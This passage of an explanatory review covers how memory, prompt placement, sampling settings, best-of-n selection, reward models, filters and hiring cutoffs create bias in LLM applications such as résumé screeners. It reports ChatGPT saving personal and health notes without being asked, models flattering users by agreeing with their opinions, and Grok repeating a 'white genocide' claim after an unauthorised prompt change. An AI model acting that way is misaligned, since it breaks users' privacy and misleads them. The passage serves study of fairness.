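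*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 of these notes from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users. A search for words such as "remember" and "save" suggested that users had asked for only 4 per cent of the notes and that ChatGPT had created the rest without being asked. About 28 per cent contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7 per cent contained especially sensitive data, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was to avoid saving sensitive details unless the user asked. Just over half the notes recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure.

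Most of the notes (84 per cent) were based directly on what the user had said. The figures on the notes' content are approximate because GPT-4o sorted the notes, and it agreed with human reviewers only 74 per cent of the time on personal data.

A model can also infer traits of the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) gives the example of a man who discussed clothing design with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, which then treated him as a woman. All the models studied made some gender assumptions that contradicted what users had explicitly told them.

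If an assistant with memory wrongly infers that someone is probably on a low income, it can carry that inference into every later interaction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "memory bias". The person may find the inference hard to correct because no official record ever contained it.

### Testing the position of a fact about the user

Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where in the prompt such information appears. They used six commercial models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. They described the user with one of 50 labels, most of them based on categories that EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The labels covered race and ethnicity, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, health, sex, gender and sexual orientation.

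Each label appeared in four ways, and a fifth condition left it out.

| Condition | System prompt | Start of the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "You are a helpful assistant." | (nothing added) |
| Stated in system prompt | "You are talking to a Christian", plus an instruction to stay true to this identity | (nothing added) |
| Implied in system prompt | The user's tastes, habits and values, plus the same instruction | (nothing added) |
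| Stated by user | "You are a helpful assistant." | "I am a Christian." |
| Implied by user | "You are a helpful assistant." | The user's tastes, habits and values |

The researchers used GPT-4o to generate hints for the implied conditions, then reviewed them. For example, the hints for a male user were that he liked action films or sports and valued brotherhood.

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 kinds of user, or 2,500 descriptions per condition. A separate classifier scored how negative each description was. If s(i, j) is the score when user i asks about group j, the researchers calculated:

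B(j) = maxᵢ s(i, j) − minᵢ s(i, j)

Bias = the average of B(j) over all the described groups

ΔBias = Bias(system prompt) − Bias(user's message)

Suppose the description of centrists scores 0.8 for a socialist user, 0.1 for a Buddhist one and something in between for everyone else. The range for centrists is then 0.7. A positive ΔBias means that descriptions varied more between users when the label was in the system prompt. These are the results for the stated labels:

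| Provider | Smaller model | ΔBias | Larger model | ΔBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Neumann and colleagues describe the effect as consistent across models, but GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. When the prompt only implied the label, the effect shrank in both Claude models and in Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the system prompt no longer produced the wider range in GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B.

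The largest differences were obvious in the text. When the system prompt labelled the user a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it labelled the user a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists lacked courage and conviction. When users stated these identities in their own messages, both received nearly the same neutral description of centrists as people who draw ideas from left and right.

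The measure depends on the two most extreme users and ignores the other 48. A wide range also doesn't mean the descriptions became harsher on average, since some may have become kinder. The error bars in the charts show how much the results varied between groups, so they can't show whether a small difference such as 0.062 is more than chance.

Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of harm. An accurate account of a persecuted group will contain many negative words. Claude 3.5 Haiku described heterosexuality as part of God's design when the system prompt identified the user as a Christian. A gay reader might find that passage negative, but the classifier would probably have detected little negative sentiment in it.

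### The ranking experiment

The second experiment concerned decisions. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios, five in each of eight areas:

- financial services
- social services
- disaster response
- healthcare
- culture and community
- education
- environment and infrastructure
- legal rights

Each scenario had four cases to rank by priority. The cases shared a basic description, but each had one feature that strengthened its claim. In the job-application scenario, one candidate had exactly the right experience, one exceeded the required skills, one had an advanced education, and one was ready to take on the role immediately.

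The group label described the person asking for the ranking, and the four cases had no race, religion or gender. The experiment therefore tests whether a model ranks the same candidates differently when the person asking belongs to a different group, as might happen if two recruiters used the same screener. It can't show whether a model ranks Black candidates below white ones.

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of cases in the same order. The score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. If two rankings of four cases differ only in the order of two neighbours, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, for a score of 0.67.

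In one organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt did. When the information was in the system prompt, the model also answered in an imitation of Black American speech, which was a representational harm regardless of the ranking.

In five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stated labels moved rankings further from the default when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, though the effects were broadly similar in size. In the larger models, implied labels had a greater effect in the user's message. Implied labels also changed the rankings more than stated ones in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

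A direct comparison of the two positions showed some disagreement in every model. The relationship to model size is unclear because the paper's text describes the larger models as less consistent between positions, but a figure caption describes them as more consistent.

Some of the reordering may have had nothing to do with identity, because the four candidates in each scenario were closely matched by design and almost any extra sentence might have changed their order. The researchers didn't test an irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, to measure how much reordering an extra sentence causes on its own.

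### Was it the position or the instruction?

Neumann and colleagues attribute their results to the position of the label, but the two versions of the prompt also differed in wording. Only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model following this literally might well attack centrists on behalf of a socialist. Some replies began as though the model itself had the identity, for example with "As someone living with a chronic condition". The system prompt with the label also replaced the line "You are a helpful assistant", which the user conditions kept.

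A cleaner test would put the label in each position both with and without the instruction. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that a hidden line of this kind can strongly affect an answer, but not how much of the effect comes from the line being in the system prompt. A deployer needs to know the cause to choose a fix, since moving the information would help if the cause is its position, and deleting the instruction would help if the cause is the instruction.

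*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this test. It used nearly the same wording in both positions and did not tell the models to stay true to an identity. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice, for users of different ages, genders and races.

The user's message had a stronger effect than the system prompt. When users stated their age, gender or race, the answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of task and trait. A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in only one. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of position, because a name is also a weaker signal than a direct statement. Weeber and colleagues nevertheless conclude that user messages have more influence, probably because they come later in the prompt, and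 note that this contradicts Neumann and colleagues.

The missing instruction is a plausible reason for the contradiction, though the studies also used different tasks and mostly different models. The only model in both was GPT-4o mini, for which Neumann and colleagues had found no effect of position on descriptions. Together, the studies give little reason to think that position alone makes system prompts more prone to bias.

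### Personal information and the quality of answers

A fact about the user can make a model's answers worse as well as different. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), researchers put user profiles into the memory of 15 models and tested the models' emotional understanding. Scores changed significantly for 11 models, and nearly all of those scored lower. Accuracy also varied with the demographic details in the profile.

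Personalization can also make responses worse for users in general. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, profiles and retrieved memories led models to make more irrelevant personal references, cover a narrower range of content and agree more with the user's opinions. The study did not compare demographic groups, but agreement with the user could explain part of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about centrists.

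The form of the information about the user matters a great deal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to two small open models and GPT-5.2. They asked for healthcare, salary and legal advice in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. Some prompts began with a memory-style note giving the user's name or stating their race and gender. Others included an earlier conversation or used African American dialect.

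Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference in answers between Black and white users. Explicit racial labels and dialect often produced a difference, though not always in the same direction. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. The way a prompt revealed a user's race affected the answers more than which race it was.

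Weeber and colleagues found a similar difference between hints and labels. Real conversation histories led to significant differences in 9 of their 24 combinations, compared with 20 when users stated the trait.

If this holds generally, memory could increase bias by turning scattered hints into a label. A model may barely react to the style of a long conversation, but react strongly once the software has reduced that conversation to "User is a Black male". None of these studies followed information from a conversation through a saved note to a later answer, so this remains a conjecture. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) offers some support, since it found that demographic profiles made models' answers more stereotyped and that spreading the same signals across a conversation reduced the effect. The study recommends that assistants remember a person's individual history rather than demographic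 labels.

### A recruiter's memory and other people's applications

A résumé screener usually stores information about the recruiter in memory but assesses other people. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated what can happen when a user's prejudices are stored in memory.

Researchers gave six models three kinds of memory software and ran 100 exchanges based on ordinary exam questions. Another model rewrote some of the questions to include a prejudiced aside. The imaginary user might blame a group for a setback, express patronising concern about the group or present a stereotype as a statistic. The question itself stayed legitimate, so a filter for open abuse would have caught little.

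After every 20 exchanges, the researchers asked the models to make decisions, such as estimating salary or creditworthiness, about people who differed in a single trait. The models could consult their memory during these tests but not add to it. Differences between groups grew as the exchanges went on, and prejudice about one kind of trait spread to decisions involving other traits.

A standing instruction to be fair helped only slightly and briefly. A second method, which attached a fairness label to each exchange before storing it, cut the growth in bias by more than half and its spread by more than 40 per cent.

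The researchers planted the prejudice deliberately, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. But the researchers identified a risk that testing the screener on a new account would miss. Two recruiters could submit the same résumé on the same day and receive different scores because one had complained about older workers a month earlier.

### When an answer should depend on the user

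Removing all information about users would also prevent some useful adaptation. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) set out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, whose developmental needs differ from those of adults. Medical advice also sometimes needs to vary with the user. Weeber and colleagues note that extreme tiredness and nausea may not signal an emergency in most men but are heart attack symptoms in many women.

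A trait should therefore affect an answer only when it changes what the correct answer is. Models can easily go beyond this when giving salary advice. Weeber and colleagues found that stating an older age raised recommended salaries by up to $5,000, perhaps because the models treated age as a sign of experience. That is reasonable if nothing else is known, but the questions already included the person's job, education and experience.

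It also matters who benefits from the adaptation and who bears the risk. Someone who tells a chatbot about a disability to get better advice can judge whether the advice improved. A job applicant gains nothing when screening software adapts to a recruiter. The software might reasonably change the language or length of its reports for the recruiter, but the recruiter's identity and opinions should not change how it ranks applicants.

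### Which providers publish their system prompts

In *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic published the system prompts of its Claude chat applications and logged changes to them. xAI regularly released the full text of the system prompts for its chatbot, Grok. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish theirs for their leading systems.

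Accounts conflict on whether xAI publishes its system prompts. In 2025 the company changed Grok 4's prompts and said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that it had shared the details on the code-hosting site GitHub. But in April 2026 Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major laboratory to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, so outsiders can compare successive versions.

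An incident at xAI shows why such a record is useful. In 2025 Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide as real and racially motivated". The company apologised, blamed an employee's unauthorised change and reversed it, according to the July 2025 edition of *Indicator System Prompt Transparency*.

Published system prompts are of limited help to an employer that uses a résumé screener. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own chat applications, leaving out the descriptions of some tools. Those prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to send prompts to the model. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes through system messages, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, so a vendor can keep its screener's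 instructions secret.

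## How sampling, scoring and filtering choose among possible outputs

A prompt sets the probabilities of many possible answers, and the application's software then selects one. Sampling, scoring and filtering all affect which answer it selects, and therefore how often applicants from different groups get a favourable result.

### Temperature and top-p

For each next word, the model computes a score z for every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be parts of words.) The software converts the scores into probabilities:

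pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature shifts probability towards words that were already probable, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose the screener has written "Overall, this candidate is" and only three words could come next.

| Temperature | "strong" | "adequate" | "weak" |
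|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.0% | 38.9% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 57.0% | 38.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.9% | 30.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 11.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses "strong" over "adequate" 60% of the time. At 0.1, it chooses "strong" almost every time. Now suppose that changing the name on the résumé swaps the two words' probabilities. The model would then call the first applicant strong more often than the second, by 20 percentage points at a temperature of 1, 77 at 0.2 and 97 at 0.1.

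With top-p, the software ranks the words by probability, keeps the smallest number of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and draws from those. With p = 0.9, it would keep "strong" and "adequate", which total 95 per cent, and never write "weak". If the probabilities for another applicant were 50 per cent for "adequate", 38 for "strong" and 12 for "weak", the top two would total only 88 per cent, so "weak" would stay in. Top-p would therefore reduce the first applicant's chance of being called weak from 5 per cent to zero but leave the second's at 12 per cent. A related setting, top-k, always keeps the same number of words.

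The software repeats this draw for every word, and each choice affects the probabilities of the words that follow. Researchers can't tell from one word how a setting will affect a whole assessment, so they have to generate text under different settings and measure the effect.

### What changed when researchers altered the settings

The first systematic tests used models that are now outdated. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 and GPT-Neo 1.3B complete phrases such as "The man worked as", generating 100 continuations per phrase at each decoding setting. They used automatic classifiers to count how many continuations were negative in tone or showed low regard for the group mentioned.

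When only top-k was changed, the share of GPT-2's continuations that showed low regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 per cent. Sampling settings could also change which group was favoured. GPT-2's text switched from favouring Christians to favouring Muslims as top-p rose past about 0.65, and the order of Black and white people in GPT-Neo's text reversed at a top-k of around 250.

Higher sampling settings generally narrowed the gaps between groups, but they did not make the text kinder. When Dhamala and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, the share of continuations with low regard rose from 26.6 to 32.9 per cent for men and from 15.6 to 28.1 per cent for women. The gap fell from 11 percentage points to about 5 because the share rose more for women.

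Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found a similar reversal in GPT-2. For ten-token continuations, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed whether text about women or text about men was more toxic. A deployer's limit on answer length can also affect measured bias. On one set of prompts, text about women was 1.07 times as toxic as text about men after ten tokens and 1.43 times as toxic after fifty.

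In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B how likely a sentence was to be veiled hate speech, changing only the group it named. They compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and concluded that low temperatures gave the most consistent scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the differences were mostly small. On one set of offensive tweets, the variation in Llama's scores between groups did not rise steadily with temperature. The standard deviation for the same sentence was roughly 0.008 at a temperature of 0, 0.08 at 0.5 and 0.045 at 1.

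Ren and colleagues ran this comparison only with a correction switched on, an instruction to give every group nearly the same score. A low temperature helped the models follow that instruction, but the researchers didn't test whether it would make an uncorrected model fairer.

Whether a high or low temperature is fairer depends on the model's most probable answer for each group. In the earlier example, the probabilities of an invitation were 52 and 48 per cent, and a temperature of zero excluded one group entirely. If the probabilities were 70 and 60 per cent, the model would invite everyone in both groups at that temperature. A higher temperature weakens the model's preference by making its choices more random, but applicants can then lose an interview by chance. A low temperature makes a bad decision repeatable, which helps in finding its cause.

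Image generators have comparable settings. Zollo and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3 to generate pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women while varying the guidance scale, which controls how far the pictures depart from familiar images. At a setting of 3, a classifier for sexual content gave the four groups similar scores. As the setting increased towards 13, the score for Latina women rose sharply, while the scores for the other groups barely changed.

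### How best-of-n amplifies a trait

With best-of-n, the screener keeps whichever of n draft assessments the reward model scores highest. Suppose a share p of the drafts has some trait, such as describing the applicant as "decisive", and the reward model always prefers drafts that have it. The final assessment lacks the trait only if all n drafts lack it. If the draws are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of final assessments with the trait is

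1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and n = 8, this selection raises the trait's frequency from 20 per cent of drafts to about 83 per cent of final assessments.

Few reward models are that single-minded. As a rough model of a partial preference, let a be the share of cases in which the trait decides the winner, and suppose that in the remaining cases the reward model chooses on unrelated grounds. The final share is then a[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + (1 − a)p. For p = 0.2 this gives:

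| Drafts (n) | Trait always decides | Decides half the time | Decides a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 23% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% | 28% |
| 8 | 83% | 52% | 33% |
| 16 | 97% | 59% | 35% |

Best-of-n can also widen a gap between groups even when the scorer treats them identically. Suppose a model calls men decisive in 20 per cent of drafts and women in 10 per cent, and the scorer always scores drafts with that word higher. If the best of eight drafts is selected, the word appears in 83 per cent of assessments of men and 57 per cent of those of women, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26. With enough drafts the gap would shrink again, because nearly every selected assessment would contain the word.

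Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee measured this kind of growth in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained small models so that answers with a particular trait also tended to be better, then applied best-of-n. In one experiment, the share of selected answers with the trait rose from 20 per cent with one draft to 60 per cent with sixteen. Another experiment started from a higher share, and its results can be compared with the formula for a scorer that always prefers the trait.

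| Drafts (n) | Measured share | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

A trait can spread even when the scorer doesn't favor it. Hahm and colleagues also used four independent reward models that, given two answers with similar content, tended to score the one without the trait higher. The trait still spread, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. It did not spread when it was unrelated to quality. A deployer could therefore test a reward model on matched pairs, find no bias, and still see best-of-n amplify one.

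The traits in these experiments included brand promotion and claims that one sex is superior. Hahm and colleagues did not measure whether the selected answers treated groups of people differently. They also leave open whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between a trait and quality. The experiments show how amplification works, but we can't infer from them how much of it occurs in a hiring tool.

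### Which stereotypes reward models prefer

Some reward models' scores depend on whether a text fits a stereotype about a group. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 16 purpose-built reward models on pairs of sentences that could both continue a short text, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. Twelve models clearly favoured the stereotypical sentences on gender, and 12 did so on occupation. None clearly favoured the contradicting sentences in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotypical sentences and seven favoured the contradicting ones.

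An overall average can hide such preferences. Skywork 8B, a widely downloaded reward model, looked almost neutral across all the pairs. Its results imply that it chose the stereotype in about 64 per cent of gender pairs and 58 per cent of occupational pairs, but only 43 per cent of race pairs and 40 per cent of religion pairs. If half of a model's drafts fitted a gender stereotype, choosing between two drafts with a 64 per cent preference for the stereotype whenever they differed would raise that share to 57 per cent, and choosing among more drafts would raise it further.

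The measured bias also depends on the test. ArmoRM 8B showed almost no gender bias in a test that changed only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, but in the stereotype test it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. Adding an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced the share of pairs in which Skywork preferred the male pronoun from about 73 per cent to 61 per cent. The study measured preferences between prepared sentences and did not run best-of-n with the models.

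### Reward models and African American Language

Reward models can also disadvantage people because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They started with a standard benchmark that gives a reward model a prompt and two replies, one known to be better. After they removed programming questions, 1,843 examples remained, nearly all in what they call White Mainstream English.

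Software then rewrote the prompts and replies in African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Speakers of African American Language had checked the rules in earlier research.

All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often after the rewriting. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Every model also scored the rewritten replies lower than the originals, with moderate to large effect sizes (Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03). Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in mainstream English.

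Results were less consistent for texts written by people. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs that matched social media posts and transcribed speech in African American Language with human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. The software's version may have scored lower partly because it sounded artificial, since raters had given the respelled texts only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts were also a poor test, because they had no prompts and most didn't resemble a chatbot's replies.

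In best-of-n, all the drafts in one run answer the same prompt, so a reward model that takes two points off every reply to a speaker of African American Language still picks the same draft. A general penalty does harm when the drafts differ in dialect, or when the software compares scores between people or against a fixed cutoff. The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, because the reward model will more often keep the worse draft.

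The generating model may also favor standard English before any selection takes place. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them were more likely to continue African American English text in standard English. Grammatical features triggered this tendency most strongly. Few drafts would then keep the user's dialect, and a reward model with the same bias would discard many of those.

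Users may not want replies in their own dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is a problem whichever dialect users prefer, because it concerns how well the better reply is identified.

### Model judges and people who pick their favourite

An application can use a general language model instead of a reward model to judge which of two answers is better. The presentation of the answers often affects these judgments. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing a single feature from answers and having GPT-4 Turbo compare the versions with and without it. Across 200 pairs per feature, the model chose the version with bold text 90 per cent of the time, the one with emojis 87 per cent and the one with a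 list 76 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the feature had no effect.

A small share of the training data can create such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues added examples favouring lists to a reward model's training data, the model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent, though the examples made up only 0.7 per cent of the data. They warn that best-of-n easily exploits such preferences because formatting is easier to change than quality. Like Hahm and colleagues, they did not measure demographic bias. The risk for a screener is indirect. If the model tends to write tidier, longer assessments of some groups, a judge that rewards tidiness will favour those assessments.

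Judges can also favour a language or dialect. According to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), comparing texts directly makes dialect bias worse. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines whether the bias of judges that compare answers in different languages is only a case of their known preference for text they assign a high probability. That preference could disadvantage any variety of English that is rare in training data. It could also lead a model to prefer its own writing, which matters when employers use models to rank résumés.

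People who choose between outputs have their own preferences. Zhang and colleagues analysed nearly 50,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, in which the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. People also liked bold text and lists, though usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. Hahm and colleagues asked people to rank their models' answers by quality. In 36 per cent of cases, the best-ranked answer had the planted trait and the worst-ranked one lacked it, while the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent.

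A recruiter who can press "regenerate" can use an informal best-of-n for some applicants and not others. Suppose each run has a 40 per cent chance of producing a score high enough for an interview. The recruiter accepts the first result for most applicants, but runs the screener once more when someone who made a good first impression scores badly. Applicants who made a good first impression then have a 64 per cent chance, since 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If everyone in one group made a good first impression and no one in the other did, the impact ratio would be 40/64, or 0.63. Neither the model nor its scores would be biased, and a log that kept only the final assessments would not show the extra runs.

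### Filters that block some groups more than others

A safety filter scores a text for toxicity or danger and blocks anything above a set cutoff. If the score depends on which group the text mentions, so does the blocking. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a model scores the same hostile sentence 0.88 when it is about Black people, 0.82 when it is about immigrants and 0.69 when it is about white people. A filter with a cutoff of 0.8 would block the first two versions and allow the third.

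Here the higher score gives some groups more protection from abuse. But if a filter reacts to the name of a group, it may also block harmless text that mentions the group, such as a person's account of their own life. Ren and colleagues tested only hateful sentences, so their study can't show how often this happens.

Dialect can have a similar effect. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which toxicity detectors were more likely to label tweets in African American Language as offensive. In some cases in their own study, changing the dialect reversed whether a reward model scored a refusal above an answer. For a question about where to euthanise a sick dog, one model scored a sympathetic reply that suggested seeing a vet above a flat refusal when the replies were in mainstream English, but did the reverse when they were in African American Language. The question about the iPhone PIN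 produced the opposite error: the refusal scored higher in mainstream English, but the reply that gave out a PIN scored higher after the rewriting. These selected examples don't measure how often such reversals happen, but they show that speakers of a dialect can receive both too many refusals and too few.

Reward models are also worse at recognising discrimination than at recognising other kinds of harm. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five leading reward models pairs of safe and unsafe replies. Four of the five did worst on discrimination. They chose the safe reply in 76 to 86 per cent of those cases, compared with 91 to 96 per cent for requests involving hazardous information. A deployer that used one of these models as a filter would catch dangerous instructions more reliably than discriminatory statements.

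In the résumé screener, a filter might react to an applicant's work for a refugee charity or a campaign against racism. If the wording of one draft triggers the filter, the software can generate another. But if the résumé itself triggers it, every draft may fail, and the result then depends on how the software handles a missing score. Recording it as zero would reject the applicant because of the filter's mistake. None of these studies measured how often filters in deployed products block or refuse different groups, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

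### Using selection to reduce bias

Best-of-n sampling can also reduce bias. If 30 per cent of drafts contain a stereotype and the scorer always ranks drafts without one higher, the final output contains a stereotype only when every draft does. With four drafts, that happens less than 1 per cent of the time (0.3⁴). Some existing reward models might help. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's study, 13 reward models had a score on a standard benchmark, and the seven ranked highest were also the seven that avoided racial stereotypes.

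However, a model that avoids stereotypes can also reject relevant text. One of those seven, InternLM2 7B, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs. If used for best-of-n, the model might discard useful answers. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it strongly preferred the relevant sentence, but it also began to favour stereotypes overall.

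A scorer that reads one assessment at a time also can't detect bias that appears only across assessments. Calling a woman "supportive" may be accurate, but the model is biased if it calls women supportive and equally qualified men decisive. To detect this pattern, the scorer has to compare versions of the same case.

Ren and colleagues tested a correction that makes such a comparison. It changes neither the weights nor the original text:

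1. The model scores a sentence several times, each time with a different group inserted.
2. The software measures how much the scores vary between groups for that sentence, and how much each group's scores vary across sentences.
3. It combines the two into a risk value. If the value reaches 0.35, it sends all the versions back to the model together.
4. A new prompt tells the model to check that only the group differs, to judge the sentence without regard to the group, and to give all the versions nearly equal scores.

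On tweets from extremist accounts, the correction cut the average between-group variance of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores from more than 0.11 to roughly 0.0001. It produced similar reductions with Llama 3.1 8B and on two other datasets.

Much of this success comes from the prompt, which instructs the model to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other and to add small offsets in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. That pattern has a variance of 0.000067, and many of the corrected results have almost exactly the same variance, so the remaining variation mostly reflects the prompt's instructions. Ren and colleagues did not check whether the corrected scores were accurate, and a few lines of ordinary code could have made them equal by averaging. The experiment shows that a deployer can make scores consistent after training, but consistent scores can still be wrong for every group.

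Deployers can also try to reduce bias in the scorer itself. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for the internal units of a reward model that responded most to features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks. They then held those units at their typical values whenever the model scored an answer, which affected less than 2 per cent of all units. Overall accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 88.96 to 89.13 per cent for one model and from 86.68 to 86.80 per cent for another.

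A simple penalty for long answers raised the second model's accuracy further, to 89.67 per cent, but made it worse at recognising when the longer answer was better. The study covered only style, so it is unclear whether the same method could remove a preference for a dialect or a gender stereotype.

When an application presents several outputs together, it can balance the set instead of scoring each output alone. Suppose a model writes short stories about nurses and makes the nurse a woman 90 per cent of the time, but a publisher wants four stories, two of them with male nurses. The software can generate a batch of drafts and choose two with male nurses and two with female nurses. With 20 drafts, it has a 61 per cent chance of finding at least two stories with male nurses, and with 40 drafts a 92 per cent chance. It would need fewer drafts if half the prompts asked for male nurses. A hiring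 tool can't use this method as easily, because balancing a shortlist by sex or race means using those characteristics to decide who gets an interview.

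## How applications turn outputs into decisions

Once the screener produces a score or an assessment, the employer needs a rule for choosing whom to interview. The rule usually reflects how many interviews the company can conduct, but it also affects how much interview rates differ between two groups.

### Setting the cutoff

Take the earlier example of two groups whose scores follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution), except that group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. If c is the cutoff, measured in standard deviations above group A's average, then

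rate(A) = 1 − Φ(c)

rate(B) = 1 − Φ(c + 0.2)

where Φ(c) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below c. Different cutoffs give these results:

| Group A invited | Group B invited | Impact ratio | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.9% | 0.92 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 25% | 19.1% | 0.76 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

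The rows differ only in the business rule that sets the cutoff. The model, the prompt and every applicant's score are the same. The impact ratio drops below four-fifths once the employer invites fewer than about 36 per cent of group A. The relative disparity in rejection rates, however, shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter. At the most lenient cutoff, the impact ratio is comfortably above four-fifths, but members of group B are 30 per cent more likely to be rejected than members of group A.

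These figures depend on the assumptions, especially that both groups' scores are equally spread out. Suppose the groups had the same average but group B's scores were a fifth less spread out. With a cutoff at the average, half of each group would be invited. With a higher cutoff, at which 10 per cent of group A would be invited, only 5.5 per cent of group B would be, and comparing average scores would not reveal this gap.

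If an employer always interviews the twenty highest-scoring applicants, the cutoff score depends on who applies. With two equally large groups, the impact ratio in this example would average about 0.82 if 50 people apply and about 0.66 if 400 apply. A popular job advertisement could therefore push the ratio below four-fifths with no change to the software.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names and other personal details from résumés, then had nine language models score about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from real applications in 2023 and 2024. They set each model's cutoff at its median score. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.81 for DeepSeek R1. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report a ratio of 0.96 for the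 company's own model. Because the applicants were real, the ratios reflect differences between their résumés as well as the models' behaviour.

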